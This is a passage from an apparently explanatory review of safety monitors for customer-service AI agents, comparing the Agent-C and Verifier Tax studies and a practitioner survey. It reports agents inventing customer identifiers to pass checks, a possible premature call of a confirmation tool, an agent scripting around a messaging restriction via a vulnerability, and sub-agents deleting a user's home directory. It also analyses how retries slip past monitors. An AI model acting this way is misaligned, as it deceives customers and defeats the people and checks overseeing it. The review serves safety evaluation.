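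The rules must also match the policy. The published condition for gift cards tests only whether the name of the payment method contains `gift_card`. By itself, this doesn't ensure that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Other rules require the customer's explicit approval, which the agent records by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. The agent could satisfy these rules by calling the tool before the customer had agreed.

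### Agent-C's effect on task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. They added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to obtain something forbidden. Across all these tasks, the share of runs that followed every rule rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

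The design should produce perfect compliance with formal rules, so the effect on completed tasks is more informative. The paper's "utility" is a safe success rate, as in the tests of Soteria. The table shows the results for the ordinary tasks in percent.

| Model and domain | Followed all rules, no safeguard | Followed all rules, Agent-C | Safe success, no safeguard | Safe success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
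| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |

The paper's summary reports that GPT-5's overall utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. These figures don't match the results by domain, which average about 61% and 64% when weighted by number of tasks. Either way, safe success rose slightly. Some of the gain may come from tasks that the agent previously completed by breaking a rule but completed in a permitted way under Agent-C.

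Protection made a larger difference when customers were hostile. Sonnet carried out the forbidden action in 5 of 17 hostile retail tasks without protection and in none with Agent-C.

Weak models gained most on the ordinary tasks. Qwen3-8B's safe success rate in retail rose from 11.3% to 42.1%. But Agent-C, the strictest monitor, didn't always have the highest rate. With Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, AgentSpec reached 38.7% and Agent-C 35.8%, although agents under AgentSpec broke a rule in about a fifth of all runs. Agent-C also slowed Qwen3-32B to an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 without a safeguard.

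### High interception with almost no safe success

In March 2026, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, reported much worse results on the same 165 ordinary tasks. They compared three designs:

- **Tool-Calling.** The model proposes actions, and the system carries them out at once.
- **Triad.** The model first plans, then proposes an action, then checks it in the role of verifier.
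- **Triad-Safety.** The design is the same, but the verifier's prompt also contains the safety rules for the domain.

The same model plays all three roles, so the verifier may share the agent's misunderstandings. After a rejection, the agent reads the verifier's criticism and tries again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the system carries out the last one anyway.

The study used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and ran each combination of model, design and task three times, for 2,970 conversations in total. The results are percentages of all tasks.

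| Model and domain | Completed, Tool-Calling | Completed safely, Tool-Calling | Completed, Triad-Safety | Completed safely, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in all but one of the settings with a verifier, where it reached 5.3%. According to the paper's summary, agents completed the task after a block in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in retail. The detailed results include some higher rates for particular kinds of block, mostly from small samples.

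The share of completed tasks changed little with a verifier, and safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without one. The table therefore doesn't support what the paper's title suggests, that the verifier made the agents less successful. The measured drawback was extra computation, since the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The recovery figures count any task completed after a block, including tasks the agent completed unsafely. GPT-OSS-20B's recovery figure of zero for safety rejections in retail comes from only three cases. In the two designs with a verifier, conversations without a rejection or a tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time. Those with only a verifier rejection succeeded 18.7% of the time, so blocking explains little of the low success rate. Success fell to 7.7% in conversations with both a rejection and a tool error.

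Most of the unsafe behaviour was inventing customer or order numbers, which Sah and colleagues found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. In one conversation, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the search, and the agent completed the task. The verifier could hardly have prevented this, because its instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's identity. The reported interception rate of 94.1% is hard to reconcile with so many invented identifiers, and is probably a poor measure of how often the verifier stops this kind of violation.

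As a remedy, Sah and colleagues propose an ordinary program that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. They haven't tested it. The program would also need to accept order numbers from the customer, or it would block the usual start of a refund conversation.

### Why the two studies disagree

The tasks were the same, but almost everything else differed.

| | Agent-C | The Verifier Tax |
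|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 with 8 to 32 billion parameters | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B |
| Simulated customer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Checker | A solver with formal rules and access to the database | The agent's own model with a different prompt |
| After a rejection | The model generates a new call, and no forbidden call takes effect | The agent reads a criticism and tries again, and the third rejected proposal takes effect |
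| Invented identifiers | The rules compare identity with the database | Any identifier without a source counts as a violation |
| Safe success without a safeguard | 11–77% | 0–3% |
| Safe success with one | 35–80% | 0–5% |

The gap existed before any safeguard acted, so the method of blocking can't be its main cause. Model size can't fully explain it either, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both of Sah and colleagues' models and still reached 42.1% in retail with Agent-C. The definition of a violation probably matters a good deal. If an agent correctly guesses a customer's email address, Agent-C's rule accepts the guess, while Sah and colleagues would count the run as unsafe. The weaker simulated customer may also have withheld or confused details, giving the agent more occasions to guess.

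The third rejected proposal had little effect on the results. Only 28 conversations reached a third rejection, and just one of them succeeded. The verifier returned the same reason all three times, so allowing more attempts would probably not have helped. Agents may need more specific help after a block, such as the remaining steps of a verified plan, which Soteria provides.

Dantas and colleagues note that the finding on the verifier tax rests on a single study and needs independent replication. A useful replication would run both monitors with the same models, simulated customer and definition of a violation. For now, the study is a good argument against letting a small model check itself, but weak evidence about monitors that apply exact rules or about current leading models.

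### Ten attempts against a 94% filter

Even an interception rate of 94% leaves a considerable risk when an agent keeps trying. If a monitor blocks each unsafe attempt with probability 0.94, independently of the others, it blocks all ten of ten attempts with probability

0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54.

At least one unsafe action gets through in 46% of such cases. The monitor would need a 99.5% chance of catching each attempt to have a 95% chance of stopping all ten.

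In practice, an agent's attempts aren't independent. If a verifier always approves invented customer names, retrying doesn't make it any likelier to catch them. An exact rule blocks a forbidden call every time the agent repeats it under the same conditions, but the agent can still succeed by finding a different action that the rules don't cover.

### Why developers leave safeguards out

Developers don't always use the safeguards they have. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with 20 people from 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering, and a survey of 80 such practitioners. Some teams knew the risks but were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance. One interviewee said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

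Two reported incidents show how instructions can fail. In one production system, an agent that was not supposed to broadcast messages spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. In the other incident, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost their instructions when their contexts overfilled and deleted the user's home directory.

Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing high-risk constraints outside the prompt by intercepting tool calls, granting only the necessary permissions, running agents in a sandbox or requiring a person's authorisation. In the survey, 80.8% rated this approach as effective, which is an opinion rather than a measured reduction in incidents. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies, so smaller firms such as the shop may have different experiences.

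A monitor on tool calls might not have stopped the agent that wrote its own scripts, because the monitor would have had to determine from the code what the scripts would do. Restricting access to the message service itself would cover more of the ways an agent could reach it.

The interviewees also said that the rules and fallback procedures teams had built around the weaknesses of older models sometimes held back the newer models that replaced them. For example, a rule that the shop's agent must ask an employee about every partial return could become unnecessary once a better model calculates those refunds reliably. The shop would still have reason to keep the rule that refunds go to the original payment method, because it protects against fraud.
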